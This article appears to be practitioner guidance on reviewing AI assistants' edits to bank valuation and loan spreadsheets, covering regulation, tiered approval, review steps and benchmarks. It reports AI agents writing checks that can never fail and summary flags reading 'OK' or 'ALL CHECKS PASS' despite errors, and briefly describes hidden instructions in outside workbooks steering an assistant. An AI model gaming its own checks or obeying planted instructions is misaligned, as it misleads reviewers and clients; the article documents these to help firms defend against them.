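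FINRA urges firms to test AI for accuracy and to log prompts and outputs. It also encourages them to design supervision specifically for agents, according to Deschamps Marquis, a lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais. Debevoise advises firms to train staff and give them approved AI tools, which reduces the risk that an analyst will upload a client's workbook to an unsupervised personal account.

### Client material, internal drafts and records

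Because an internal draft falls under general supervision, a broker-dealer can decide how closely to check it. When the firm sends a valuation to a client, FINRA's Rule 2210 on communications normally applies as well, and the content must be fair, balanced and not misleading.

Rule 2210 generally requires a principal to approve material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A company that can afford a $900 million acquisition would normally count as an institutional investor. The firm may check communications to such clients after sending them, provided it has written review procedures, trains its staff and does follow-up checks. The rule could therefore allow an AI edit to reach the client before a principal has seen it.

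The requirements are stricter if the bank gives a fairness opinion, a formal statement that the price is fair from a financial point of view, and expects public shareholders to see it. FINRA's Rule 5150 requires the bank to have a written process for deciding whether its valuation analyses are appropriate. If a committee approves the opinion, people from outside the deal team have to take part. This is close to an independent review, although the committee might examine the method without checking the formulas.

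Calling a workbook a draft does not remove the duty to keep records. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep copies of communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. If the analyst emails the edited model to a colleague, that email would normally count. Prompts and intermediate versions may or may not count, depending on what they contain and how the firm uses them. If the firm logs all of them, as FINRA suggests, it does not have to decide case by case.

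The firm can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite, or in a system that logs every change and deletion, when it was made and who made it. A log on a sheet inside the workbook, like the one Claude for Excel can keep, would not be enough on its own.

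## Which changes need a person's approval, and whose?

If an AI edit affects figures for a client, a lender or published accounts, someone who neither made the edit nor instructed the assistant should approve it before anyone relies on the result. For private scratch work, the analyst's own check is enough. Between these extremes, the rules leave most of the choice to the firm. The number of changed cells is a poor guide to what approval an edit needs. In the acquisition model, changing the discount rate, a single cell, could move the equity value about 17 times as far as the 12 faulty interest cells did.

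### Four questions that set the level of review

A firm can set the level of approval for a change by asking what the output is for, which part of the model changes, whether someone can undo the change in time, and whether an automated check would detect an error. The output's use determines the starting level.

| Level | Use of the output | Reviewer | Timing | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
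| 1 | Private scratch work | The analyst who made the request | Before using the result | A copy of the original workbook |
| 2 | Shared working model | The same analyst; a colleague samples edits | Analyst before sharing, colleague afterwards | Both versions, the request and the change log |
| 3 | Internal decision, such as a budget or a non-binding bid | An independent reviewer | Before the decision | The Level 2 records and the reviewer's notes |
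| 4 | Client, credit or reported figures, or a binding price | The person responsible for the assumptions, and an independent reviewer who has the source documents | Plan before the edit, workbook before release, sample of approvals afterwards | The Level 3 records, the approved plan and the source documents, in storage that users cannot alter |

At Levels 3 and 4, the analyst still checks the edit first. The answers to the other three questions can each move an edit by one level, but never below Level 1 or above Level 4.

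An edit needs a higher level of approval if it changes a key assumption, a calculation method or one of the model's own checks, and a lower level if it changes only the model's appearance. Changes to the checks need more approval because an assistant that loosens the balance-sheet test also weakens every later review that relies on it.

An edit also needs a higher level of approval if someone might rely on the result before a reviewer can reverse it. Microsoft warns that once a user saves Copilot's changes, everyone with access to the file can see them, including colleagues who have it open. Copilot edits only workbooks that recalculate automatically, so the outputs change at once. If a colleague copies the new equity value into a board paper, undoing the edit in Excel corrects the workbook but not the paper. Working on a copy avoids this, and Anthropic and OpenAI recommend it for larger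 or more important edits.

An edit needs a lower level of approval if an automated check would catch any material error the edit could introduce. Few edits meet this condition, because most checks catch only one kind of mistake.

This scheme is a synthesis, not a published standard, and rests partly on the guidance described earlier. The OCC and COSO link the amount of oversight to risk, and the OCC's risk tiers depend partly on whether a bank can reverse a decision. Independent review follows the American bank supervisors' principle of effective challenge, and the evidence column reflects the PCAOB staff's warning that a signature proves little by itself. The approved plan comes from the assistants' features and their makers' advice. The number of levels, the one-level moves and the line between Levels 2 and 3 are matters of judgement. A firm that knows what its errors cost could use the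 break-even rule to move that line.

### Applying the levels to three kinds of edit

| Edit | Starting level | Part of the model | Undo in time? | Automated check | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the closing date in the model that sets the price | 4 | Up (already at the top) | Yes | No change | 4 |
| Move the closing date in a private copy | 1 | Up | Yes | No change | 2 |
| Reformat the valuation sheet in the model that sets the price | 4 | Down | Yes | Down | 2 |
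| Change the discount rate for a non-binding bid | 3 | Up | Yes | No change | 4 |

Automated checks don't reduce the review the closing-date edit needs, because the balance sheet still balances with the faulty interest formula. The firm could add a rule that compares each quarter's interest with 2% of the loan balance. That would catch the missing $8 million, but not a wrong maturity date or a fee left in the old quarter.

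The same edit needs less review in a private copy that the analyst uses only to get a rough idea of how a later closing affects cash. If the team then pastes that debt schedule into the main model, the schedule needs a Level 4 review, even if the analyst already checked it carefully.

Reformatting drops two levels only if the firm compares every value and formula before and after the edit. Such a comparison would have caught the changed value in the Atlassian valuation. It must also cover comments, colours that carry meaning, and hidden rows like those in the Lehman sale. A firm that cannot make this comparison should review the reformatting at Level 3.

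Changing the discount rate is the reverse case, a small edit with a large effect. Suppose the valuation assumes that the business will produce $90 million of cash a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth $900 million. At 9% it is worth $1 billion, and the equity value rises from $520 million to $620 million, or 19%. The assistant can make this change perfectly, but whether 9% is the right rate depends on the returns that investors require, which no fixed rule in the workbook can settle. The person responsible for the valuation therefore has to approve the rate before the edit. The independent reviewer's job is to confirm that the new rate reaches every formula that should use it.

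### Approving each cell, the finished batch or a later sample

A reviewer can approve each cell change as it happens, approve the whole edit once it is finished, or check a sample of edits afterwards. Rough figures for the 240-cell acquisition edit show how much the three options differ.

| | Each cell change | Finished batch | One edit in ten, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time per edit | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes on average |
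| Fatigue | High, with 240 approvals | Moderate, with 20 decisions | Low |
| Context | One cell at a time | The whole workbook, while the analyst remembers the request | The whole workbook, but the analyst may have forgotten the reasons |
| Chance of finding a given error | Unknown | About 60%, before release | About 6%, after release |

The two hours are based on 30 seconds per cell. The 45 minutes is how long students took to inspect about 20 formulas in an experiment, and 60% is the average detection rate in laboratory studies.

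Approving every cell separately takes the most time and hides the context. For the interest row, the reviewer would see a formula that multiplies a loan balance by a rate, which looks right. Only someone who checks which quarter the balance comes from would see the mistake. The other 11 cells in the row would look just as reasonable. If this is the only wrong decision in the edit, 228 of the 240 cells are correct, so the reviewer soon learns to approve cells without reading them.

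Individual approval works better for a few unusual actions that a person can judge in isolation. Anthropic says Claude for Excel shows a confirmation pop-up for functions that fetch outside data, run code or open files. A user doesn't need to understand the rest of the model to decide whether a valuation should send data to a website.

Approving the finished batch suits most of the important edits because the reviewer can follow a change from the loan agreement through to the valuation. Claude helps by highlighting each cell it updates and adding a comment, and Copilot now marks modified areas too, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Added These New Features to Excel in April 2026* (2026). But a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted cells will miss anything the assistant forgot to change. For example, if it forgets to move the loan's arrangement fee to the new quarter, the fee won't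 be highlighted. Batches can also grow too large to review well, so a firm may want to split an edit with 100 decisions into several smaller batches.

Sampling happens too late to protect a decision that relied on the edit. It fits Level 2, where mistakes are easy to correct, and it can test whether approvals at the higher levels are working. The reviewer needs the original request as well as the workbook.

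A firm can also approve the plan before the assistant changes anything. Copilot's plan mode lets the user confirm the approach, and OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to list the sheets and ranges it will modify. For the acquisition edit, a list of ranges would not show whether the assistant will move the first repayment with the closing date, so the analyst should also ask it to list each decision and the clause in the loan agreement that supports it. A reviewer could then correct a misunderstanding in minutes, before the assistant copies it across a row.

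Plan approval cannot replace a review of the finished workbook. The plan might correctly state that interest equals the opening balance times 2%, but the assistant could still link the wrong column. Level 4 therefore includes both checks, one of the plan for faulty reasoning and one of the workbook for mistakes in carrying it out.

### Why the analyst should not be the only reviewer

The analyst checks the result first, but the request also needs checking. The request for the acquisition model left out repayments and day counts, so an analyst who compares the result with the request will not notice that they are missing.

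A second check can remove more errors when someone other than the analyst does it, mainly because that person can find mistakes in the request. Suppose 30% of the errors in a set of edits come from mistaken or incomplete requests, and the analyst finds none of these but 60% of the others. After the analyst's check, 58% of all errors remain. If the analyst checks again and finds 60% of the remaining errors of other kinds, 41% remain. If an independent reviewer who finds 60% of both kinds does the second check instead, 23% remain. The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two people don't tend to miss the same errors.

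The analyst may also be tempted to accept the result because a deadline is close and the workbook looks finished, or because the number is the one the team was hoping for, as it was at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office.

To check the change independently, a reviewer should read the loan agreement before the assistant's summary. A colleague who relies on the analyst's explanation of the loan will repeat the analyst's mistake, and one who asks the same assistant to check the file may repeat it too. If a firm has no second reviewer, its finance director can recalculate the interest instead.

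### What Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI advise

All three makers tell users to review the output, but their products control edits in different ways.

| Product | Control before or during an edit | Maker's warning or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel | Opens in direct editing mode; users can switch to plan mode | Avoid using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance |
| Claude for Excel | Warns before overwriting data; asks for confirmation of certain risky operations | Not for final client deliverables without human review, or audit-critical calculations without verification |
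| ChatGPT for Excel | Asks for permission before changing a workbook, according to the launch announcement | Copy important files first; review formulas and changed cells |

The warning about finance seems to conflict with another Microsoft support page, which says Copilot can help update budgets and create financial models. One way to reconcile them is that Copilot may help build the model but should not make the decision. But people base decisions on models, so letting staff use Copilot on a valuation is reasonable only if the bank reviews the work.

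OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) described ChatGPT's permission request in March, when the add-in was in beta. The add-in has since moved to general release, so a firm should check that its own version and settings still include this request. At launch, OpenAI left the add-in off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled it for particular users, which gives a firm the chance to train people before they can edit anything with it.

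None of these controls provides an independent review, because the analyst who typed the prompt is normally the one who approves the plan, pop-up or permission request. The confirmations also concern security and data loss more than financial judgement. Changing a discount rate from 10% to 9% is not on Anthropic's list of operations that need confirmation. It might trigger the warning about overwriting data, but that warning would look the same if the new rate were 90%.

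Some products let users reduce the number of approval prompts. For apps connected to ChatGPT, such as outside data sources, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options including allowing one action, allowing future low-risk actions, and always allowing. An analyst tired of prompts could turn a single approval into a standing one, so a firm should decide who may choose these settings on Level 3 and 4 work. Coherent's *Agent modes and approvals*, a guide to another workbook agent, recommends starting in read-only mode and switching only when the user wants an edit. This is a sensible default for models that support real decisions.

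The seller in the acquisition might send its forecast as a workbook, and the analyst might ask the assistant to copy figures from it. Anthropic warns that files from outside the firm can contain hidden instructions, for example in a comment, that lead Claude to alter financial records or disclose data. In testing, it found rare scenarios in which this worked, and it advises using the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets. If a firm must use an outside file, someone should inspect it and copy the figures by hand.

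Approval also needs a record that survives the session. Claude for Excel stores its chat history in the user's browser, where the user can clear it, and its activity does not appear in Enterprise audit logs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Enterprise customers can retrieve sessions through the Compliance API, a data feed for monitoring, though this coverage is still in public beta. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes how administrators can also send prompts and the assistant's actions to their own logging system. A firm has to set up such a record before the edit.

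### Microsoft's limits on the COPILOT function

Microsoft set stricter limits for the COPILOT function, a separate feature that it has since withdrawn. The function let users call an AI model from a cell formula. A typical use was sorting customer comments into categories. Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations, lookups within the workbook, and work with legal or regulatory consequences, including financial reporting. Its answer could change each time the sheet recalculated, so the workbook might later show a different value from the one a reviewer had approved.

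An ordinary formula written by an assistant does not have this problem. It may be wrong, but it stays the same until someone changes it, so an approval remains meaningful.

In August, Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced that the function, which had never left preview, would end on 14 September. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not make clear whether existing formulas would keep working. Office Watch advised users to replace them with fixed values. That keeps the numbers but makes AI answers look like typed inputs, with no visible origin. A reviewer who finds "COPILOT" in an old version of a model should check the values that replaced it against their sources.

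The function also displayed the same warning with every answer, right or wrong, saying that AI-generated content might be incorrect, so the warning could not help a reader decide which cells to check.

### What banks have disclosed

Banks have disclosed more about where they use AI than about who approves its work. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large American banks using agents in trading, treasury and wealth management. Investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citigroup use Felix, an agent from the start-up Rogo, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*. Analysts are modelling transactions faster with AI, and some bankers say clients now expect financial models sooner. If the deadline shortens by as much time as the assistant saves, the reviewer gets no extra time to check the model.

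Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but has now limited Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*. The November article gives productivity and risk management as the reasons. Coding agents can also edit workbooks, so restricting who can use them reduces the number of edits that need approval. Someone still has to review the specialists' work.

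Other banks have chosen differently. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled applications through a central platform with its own controls. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit. This responsibility gives developers a good reason to check the code, but it doesn't correct misunderstandings they don't know they have.

Goldman keeps a person in the loop for its trade accounting and client onboarding agents, according to an outside commentator in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, who argues that banks need several layers of safeguards for such work. An Anthropic executive interviewed for the article stresses that Claude links its conclusions to their sources. Source links speed up review, but in the acquisition model a link to the right loan agreement would not prove that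 the assistant had read the repayment clause correctly.

PYMNTS also surveyed chief financial officers at firms using or testing AI agents. Of these, 43% said they would give agents moderate access to their systems with human approval, and none would allow full access. What the executives would permit may differ from what their staff do. As of the end of November 2026, large banks do not appear to have published approval rules for AI edits to valuation or lending workbooks, so the four levels cannot be compared with an industry norm.

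People may also become less able to review an assistant's work. Chris Churchman, a partner at Goldman, worries that bankers who spend their time adjusting AI systems and relying on the output will lose their analytical skills and judgement, eFinancialCareers reports. This is one person's concern rather than a measured effect. A firm could guard against it by having junior analysts build some debt schedules by hand before they review an assistant's.

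### When to loosen or tighten a level

The best reason to loosen an approval level is the firm's own record of independently reviewed edits of the same kind. A better benchmark score is not enough, because the test may not resemble the firm's workbooks. The record must also be long. If reviewers find no material errors in 20 edits, the long-run share of edits in which they would find one could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only 60% of the edits that contain material errors, the share that contain one could be as high as about 23%.

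A firm should loosen approval requirements for one type of edit at a time, because an assistant's good record on updating exchange rates is little evidence that it can change loan terms correctly. A new automated check can also justify a lower level of approval if it catches planted examples of every material error that the edit could cause.

A firm should need less evidence to tighten a level of review than to loosen it, because a mistaken approval can do far more harm than an unnecessary review. One material error that reaches a lender is a good reason to review similar edits more closely until the firm knows the cause. So is an edit outside the request, even a harmless one, because the reviewer can no longer check only the cells that should have changed.

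A change of AI model should also prompt a review of the approval rules. According to Microsoft, a user's choice of model in Copilot lasts only until Excel closes, and then the program returns to its default. An analyst could build a good record with Claude on Monday and use a GPT model on Tuesday without noticing. New templates and heavier workloads for reviewers can also make an old record unreliable.

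If a reviewer accepts 200 edits in a row without a correction, either the assistant is performing exceptionally well or the reviewer has stopped checking them. The firm can find out which by planting a known error in a test copy and sending it through the normal review.

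## What should the reviewer check, and what can software check first?

Software should check the edit first. In seconds it can list the cells that changed and find broken or inconsistent formulas, which leaves the reviewer more time for questions that no fixed rule can answer, such as whether the assistant understood the loan agreement. An edit that passes the software's checks can still be wrong, because many serious errors break no rule and the assistant may have written the checks itself.

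### The review in order

ICAEW's *How to Review a Spreadsheet* divides the review of a whole workbook into five stages: its purpose and risk, its structure, the input data, the reasonableness of the results, and the individual formulas. ICAEW's *The auditors review of management spreadsheets* recommends the same stages to auditors. A reviewer of an AI edit can also compare the workbook with its earlier version. The eight steps below adapt ICAEW's advice to reviewing AI edits, and the last column gives an error in the acquisition model that each step can expose.

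| Step | Mainly done by | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original | Analyst | None, but step 2 depends on it |
| 2. Compare the two versions cell by cell | Software | An interest cell holds 8.0 instead of a formula |
| 3. Confirm that nothing outside the request changed | Reviewer | Revenue growth goes from 4% to 5% |
| 4. Recalculate | Both | Interest uses the loan balance from the wrong column |
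| 5. Run automated checks | Software | Repayments increase the loan balance |
| 6. Trace changed inputs to their source | Reviewer | The closing date reads 30 July |
| 7. Test extreme values | Both | The arrangement fee stays in the old quarter |
| 8. Judge the method and assumptions | Reviewer | Interest accrues on a 365-day year instead of 360 |

Judgement comes last because a repair at an earlier step can change the numbers the reviewer is judging. But before opening the edited file, the reviewer should read the request and the loan agreement and list what ought to change, so that omissions are easier to spot. For the acquisition edit, the list would include the closing date, the first interest period, the arrangement fee and possibly the repayment dates.

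ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) advises firms to match the amount of testing to the risk. For private scratch work, the first five steps may be enough.

### Comparing the two versions

The Excel add-ins edit the open workbook, so the analyst has to save a read-only copy before the first request. The analyst should also keep the version of the loan agreement used for the edit, because an edit that matches one draft can contradict the next.

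Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare shows differences in values, formulas and formatting. It includes hidden sheets and colours each difference by type, according to *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*. Typed values appear in green, so an 8.0 in a row of interest formulas stands out. The tool comes only with Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise, according to *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare*.

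Subtracting one sheet from the other with homemade formulas is a much weaker check. Ablebits' *How To Compare Two Excel Files for Differences* points out that this method misses changes to formulas and that one inserted row makes every row below it look different.

The comparison of the acquisition model will list far more than 240 cells, because every result that depends on the debt schedule has also changed. The reviewer should start with the cells whose contents were edited and group those that share a formula, which reduces the 240 cells to roughly 20 patterns.

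Excel's R1C1 view makes the patterns easier to read because it shows each reference by its distance from the formula. In the acquisition model, the interest formula should use the opening balance in its own column. The faulty version contains `C[-1]`, meaning one column to the left, in all 12 cells. In the normal view, the reviewer would see a G instead of an H, which is easy to overlook. In either view, the reviewer has to know which column is right.

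Next, the reviewer compares the list of changes with the request. Moving the closing date should not affect the target company's sales, so every figure on the revenue sheet should stay the same. If the assistant raised revenue growth from 4% to 5%, sales in the tenth year would be about 10% too high. The revenue formulas would not change, so the reviewer has to compare their results as well.

Some changes are outside the visible cells. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) tells reviewers to look for hidden sheets, rows and columns, and for links to other files. A sheet set to "very hidden" in Excel does not appear in the usual list of hidden sheets. ICAEW suggests using a formula to count the sheets and comparing the total with the number of visible tabs.

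Reviewers need to read the change itself as well as the assistant's explanation of it. *Use AI to inspect the workbook, not to certify the numbers* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives an illustrative case in which an AI changes a gross-margin formula from `H8/H5` to `(H8+H9)/H5`. The AI's stated reason is to include service revenue, but H8 already includes it. If H8 were 80, H9 were 10 and H5 were 200, the reported margin would rise from 40% to 45%. The reason sounds sensible, and a reviewer would find the double count only by tracing H8 back to the detail sheet.

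### Recalculating the results

The reviewer should force a full recalculation before reading any result, because the numbers on screen may be out of date. Excel can be set to recalculate only when the user presses F9, and people forget to press it. Poeltl and colleagues also found that some files a coding agent produced showed #NAME? errors in their formulas only after recalculation.

Recalculating the workbook only repeats its own arithmetic, so the reviewer should also work out the main results another way. For the acquisition model, a calculator is enough to show that half a year's interest on $400 million at 8% is $16 million, while the edited model shows $8 million. This is probably the quickest way to find the faulty interest formula, and it works even if the reviewer has never looked at it.

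More complex results need more checking. When a wrong answer would have serious consequences, ICAEW suggests that two people build the calculation separately and reconcile their answers. That could double the cost, so a firm might do it only for the few figures that the price or the loan depends on.

### What automated checks catch

Software is good at applying the same rule to thousands of cells. Each rule also has a blind spot.

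| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances in every period | An entry that changes only one side | The missing interest, which lowers neither side |
| No cell shows an error code | A reference to a deleted cell | An error that a formula has turned into zero |
| Formulas match along each row | One cell that differs from its neighbours | A wrong formula copied along the whole row |
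| No typed numbers among formulas | An interest cell that holds 8.0 | A wrong value in an input cell |
| Totals agree with their parts and across sheets | A cost line left out of a total | The same wrong number in both places |

Excel has some of these rules built in. If the user selects a row and presses Ctrl+\, Excel highlights cells whose formulas differ from the rest. Spreadsheet Compare can report typed-in totals and broken formulas, according to Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*. The consistency rule is particularly useful for checking edits by AI, which ICAEW describes as "notorious" for changing formulas partway across a forecast.

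`IFERROR` can hide a broken formula. If the assistant writes `IFERROR(balance*rate,0)` and the link to the balance breaks, the cell shows zero instead of an error code. For each `IFERROR` the assistant added, the reviewer should ask which error it is meant to handle.

A balance sheet can also pass its test because someone forced it to balance. Suppose assets are $8 million too low and the assistant adds an "other assets" line equal to whatever is missing. The two sides now agree, but the mistake remains. ICAEW's 2026 checklist tells reviewers to look for such balancing figures.

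The checks have to cover every period. The buyer repays nothing in 2027, so a check on that year alone would miss an error in the sign of the repayments. Suppose the first repayment, in 2028, is $20 million. If the cash flow statement correctly takes $20 million out of cash but the debt schedule adds $20 million to the loan, the balance sheet is out by $40 million. If the cash flow statement instead takes its figure from the change in the loan balance, cash also rises by $20 million, and the balance sheet balances in every year despite the error. A separate check that the loan is zero at maturity would catch the error in both cases.

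ICAEW recommends a small tolerance in each check, so that rounding does not make the check fail. The tolerance has to be much smaller than a material error.

General error-checking programs are a poor substitute for rules written for the model, as the experiment described earlier showed. They examine a single file and use guesswork to flag suspicious cells. Comparing two versions shows which cells changed, but not whether the changes are right.

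### Tracing inputs and testing the model

Each input the assistant changed needs a source outside the workbook. For the acquisition edit, the reviewer compares the closing date with the revised purchase agreement, and the interest rate, loan amount and maturity with the loan agreement. No rule inside the workbook would flag a closing date of 30 July, because it is a valid date.

The reviewer then changes some inputs in a copy of the model and checks whether the results move as they should. ICAEW advises predicting the effect first. This matters because almost any movement can seem reasonable once the reviewer has seen it.

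| Test in the acquisition model | Result to expect | What an error would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the interest rate from 8% to 10% | 2027 interest rises by $4 million | It rises by $2 million, because the third quarter is missing |
| Set the loan to zero | Interest and repayments fall to zero | One quarter still shows 8.0 |
| Move the closing date to 30 September | The loan and its fee move to the new date | The fee stays where it was |
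| Raise the interest rate to 30% | Cash falls to about -$13 million, or the model shows new borrowing | Cash stops at zero and nothing reports the shortfall |

The reviewer can also test the edited model against the original workbook by setting the closing date back to 31 March. The results should match. Interest for 2027 should be $24 million, for three quarters, but the faulty formula gives $16 million. The test would also expose the change to revenue growth. It would not show whether the repayment dates should move with the closing date, because both readings of the loan agreement give the same result when the closing date is 31 March.

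### What only a person can judge

Some errors pass every test because the model correctly calculates the wrong thing. Suppose the loan agreement charges interest by the day on a 360-day year. Interest for the 184 days from 30 June to the end of 2027 is then $16.36 million. A model that uses a 365-day year gives $16.13 million. Both figures are close to the reviewer's rough estimate of $16 million, and both change as expected when the interest rate changes. To catch the error, the reviewer has to find the day-count clause in the loan agreement.

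A wrong definition of profit can do more damage. Lenders often limit a borrower's debt to a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Suppose the limit is 4.5 times EBITDA, and a company has $400 million of debt and EBITDA of $95 million, including a one-off gain of $10 million from selling a building. The ratio is 4.2, so the company complies. But if the loan agreement excludes one-off gains, EBITDA is $85 million and the ratio is 4.7, so the company is in breach, even though the division is correct in both cases.

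Assumptions can also be unsuitable even when no single cell is wrong. Revenue growth of 10% may be reasonable for a year or two, but over ten years it multiplies sales by 2.6. ICAEW suggests asking what market share that would imply and whether competitors would let it happen. ICAEW's 2026 checklist adds physical limits, such as the capacity of the company's factories.

An experienced reviewer may be able to turn some of these judgements into rules for next time. For example, a test could check that interest uses the day count recorded from the agreement, although someone would still have to record the correct day count.

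If the review leads to corrections, the analyst should save the reviewed version and compare it with the corrected one. An assistant that repairs the interest formula may also change other cells, so the earlier approval covers only the cells that stayed the same and do not depend on the repair.

### Checks that cannot fail

AI assistants often add their own checks to a workbook, and some of these are falsely reassuring. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. This check can never fail, because an average always lies within that range.

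Suppose a company's revenue over five years was $80 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $120 million. A forecast of $100 million, the average, passes the check, but it implies that a company that has grown every year will lose a sixth of its sales. A useful check would compare the forecast with evidence that was not used to make it, such as signed orders or a competitor's growth.

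Most of the agents in the study tested their financial models only against the models' own figures, even though the house standards they were given called for comparing key results with outside benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 made outside comparisons more often than the others, but it sometimes derived the "outside" range from the financial model's own inputs.

The assistant could make the same mistake in the acquisition model by adding a check that interest on the income statement equals interest on the debt schedule. This check would pass because both figures are zero for the third quarter. A better check would take the loan amount, interest rate and time since closing from the model's inputs and multiply them. That gives $16 million for 2027 and exposes the error, provided the inputs are right.

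### A flag that shows "OK" when a check is broken

Many models summarise their checks in one cell, called a *master flag*. ICAEW recommends showing it on every sheet, so a faulty flag can mislead people throughout the workbook. In one workbook built by Grok 4.6, the flag used this formula:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts how many of the 24 cells contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But a broken check shows an error value such as #VALUE!, which the formula doesn't count. The flag therefore shows "OK" when the model's most important check has stopped working.

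A safer version counts the checks that passed and requires all of them. If a successful check shows "PASS", the formula is:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"PASS")=ROWS(D7:D30),"OK","FAIL")`

| State of the 24 checks | Original flag | Safer flag |
|---|---|---|
| All show PASS | OK | OK |
| One shows FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| One shows #VALUE! | OK | FAIL |
| One is blank | OK | FAIL |

The safer version can still fail if someone deletes a row that contains a check, because the range shrinks to 23 cells and the flag can remain "OK". A firm can prevent this by keeping the expected number of checks in a labelled cell and using that cell in place of `ROWS(D7:D30)`. Neither version tests the quality of the checks themselves.

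Poeltl and colleagues found misleading flags in dozens of workbooks from several agents. In one workbook, Claude Opus 5 reported "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors. Its flags in the Excel add-in were often plain text or permanently green, so they could not turn red when a check failed.

A reviewer can test a flag in a minute by putting an error in a copy of the workbook. Adding $1 million to one side of the balance sheet should turn the flag to "FAIL", and so should typing a word into a cell where a check expects a number. If the flag stays "OK" after either change, nobody should rely on it.

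### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can help a reviewer decide where to look. *Use AI to inspect the workbook, not to certify the numbers* suggests having it trace what feeds the key results, explain unfamiliar formulas, group repeated formulas and point out inconsistencies. It should work on a read-only copy so it cannot add errors.

The AI judge in MBABench-2.0 worked under favourable conditions, with an expert's solution and a list of specific criteria. On 12 workbooks that experts also graded, it missed 11.1% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 1.82% of the criteria that the workbooks met, or about 25 missed faults and 17 false alarms in 1,152 verdicts. A firm's second AI would probably miss more, because it has no expert solution to compare with. The assistants' poor scores at debugging also suggest this.

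Running the review again can produce different findings. When the researchers had the judge grade 90 workbooks three times, it reached the same verdict all three times on 90% of the criteria. Using a different model also helps a little, because each model flags possible faults that the other passes, though some of these may be false alarms. When a judge based on Claude Fable 5.1 disagreed with the usual one, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the Claude judge reported the fault in 60% of cases and the GPT judge in the other 40%.

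The study found no sign that an AI judge was more lenient towards work by its own maker's models. The gap between a Claude agent and a GPT agent was 11.28 points under the GPT judge and 11.58 under the Claude judge. That 0.3-point difference is small enough to be chance.

The shared mistakes described earlier are a more serious limit, because matching answers can look like confirmation even when both come from the same wrong assumption.

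A firm can reduce this risk by giving the second AI different evidence. The reviewer can give it the loan agreement without the workbook, ask for the interest due each quarter, and compare its answer with the workbook. The AI cannot simply accept a plausible formula, because it has not seen one. It may still misread the agreement, so a person has to check the clause it relied on. ICAEW suggests the simpler tactic of asking the same question in a slightly different way and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the reviewer has a reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

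The reviewer should treat an AI's report of an error differently from a report that there are none. If the AI reports that the interest formula uses the wrong column, a person can confirm this in a minute by looking at the cell, but a report of no errors doesn't identify any cell to check. Schnoor told ICAEW that he has asked an AI to check for things such as links to other files and received a wrong answer, which the AI acknowledged as soon as he pointed out the links. The reviewer should therefore not treat a second AI's report of no errors as a reason to skip any of the eight steps.

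## How can a firm measure accuracy and prove it to an auditor?

A firm can measure an assistant's accuracy by having it repeat past edits and comparing the results with workbooks that experts have checked. To convince an auditor, the firm also needs a random sample of real edits and a record of how staff reviewed them. About 60 edits without a material error can show that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Few teams could collect that many before the developer changes the assistant.

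### Building a test set from past work

The best source of test tasks is the firm's own archive. For each past edit, the firm needs the workbook from before the edit, the original request, the source documents and a reference workbook. The version staff finished at the time is only a draft of the reference workbook, because it may contain errors that nobody noticed.

Lau and colleagues based each BankerToolBench task on a job that a banker had done before, and at least four bankers worked on each one. One banker wrote the request and completed the task, a second reviewed everything until both were satisfied, and two more had to accept the result. A firm could manage with two people if the second attempts the edit before seeing the first person's version.

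The assistant should get only the documents that the analyst had at the time. If it also gets the final loan agreement, signed a month later, the test becomes easier than the real job. The request should keep its original wording, including any gaps. When the loan agreement leaves a choice open, the reference solution should list every acceptable answer and record whether the assistant should have asked for clarification.

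The firm should pick most of its test tasks at random from the past year, because staff who choose from memory tend to remember unusual edits. It can add rare but dangerous cases, such as a change of currency, but should report those scores separately. It should also hide some tasks from the people who adjust the assistant's instructions. Otherwise, they may keep adjusting until the assistant passes the tests without getting better at anything else. Lau and colleagues similarly hold back private tasks to see whether AI models have been fitted to the public ones.

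### Scoring decisions, workbooks and severity

A single score can hide whether a mistake is harmless or serious. BankerToolBench gives each criterion a weight of 10 if it is critical, 5 if major, 3 if minor and 1 if nice to have. Suppose that, of the 20 decisions in the acquisition edit, four are critical, six major, six minor and four nice to have, for a total weight of 92.

| Only mistake in the edit | Decisions right | Weighted score | Every decision right? | Free of critical and major errors? |
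|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest uses the wrong column (critical) | 95% | 89% | No | No |
| A date label has the wrong format (nice to have) | 95% | 99% | No | Yes |

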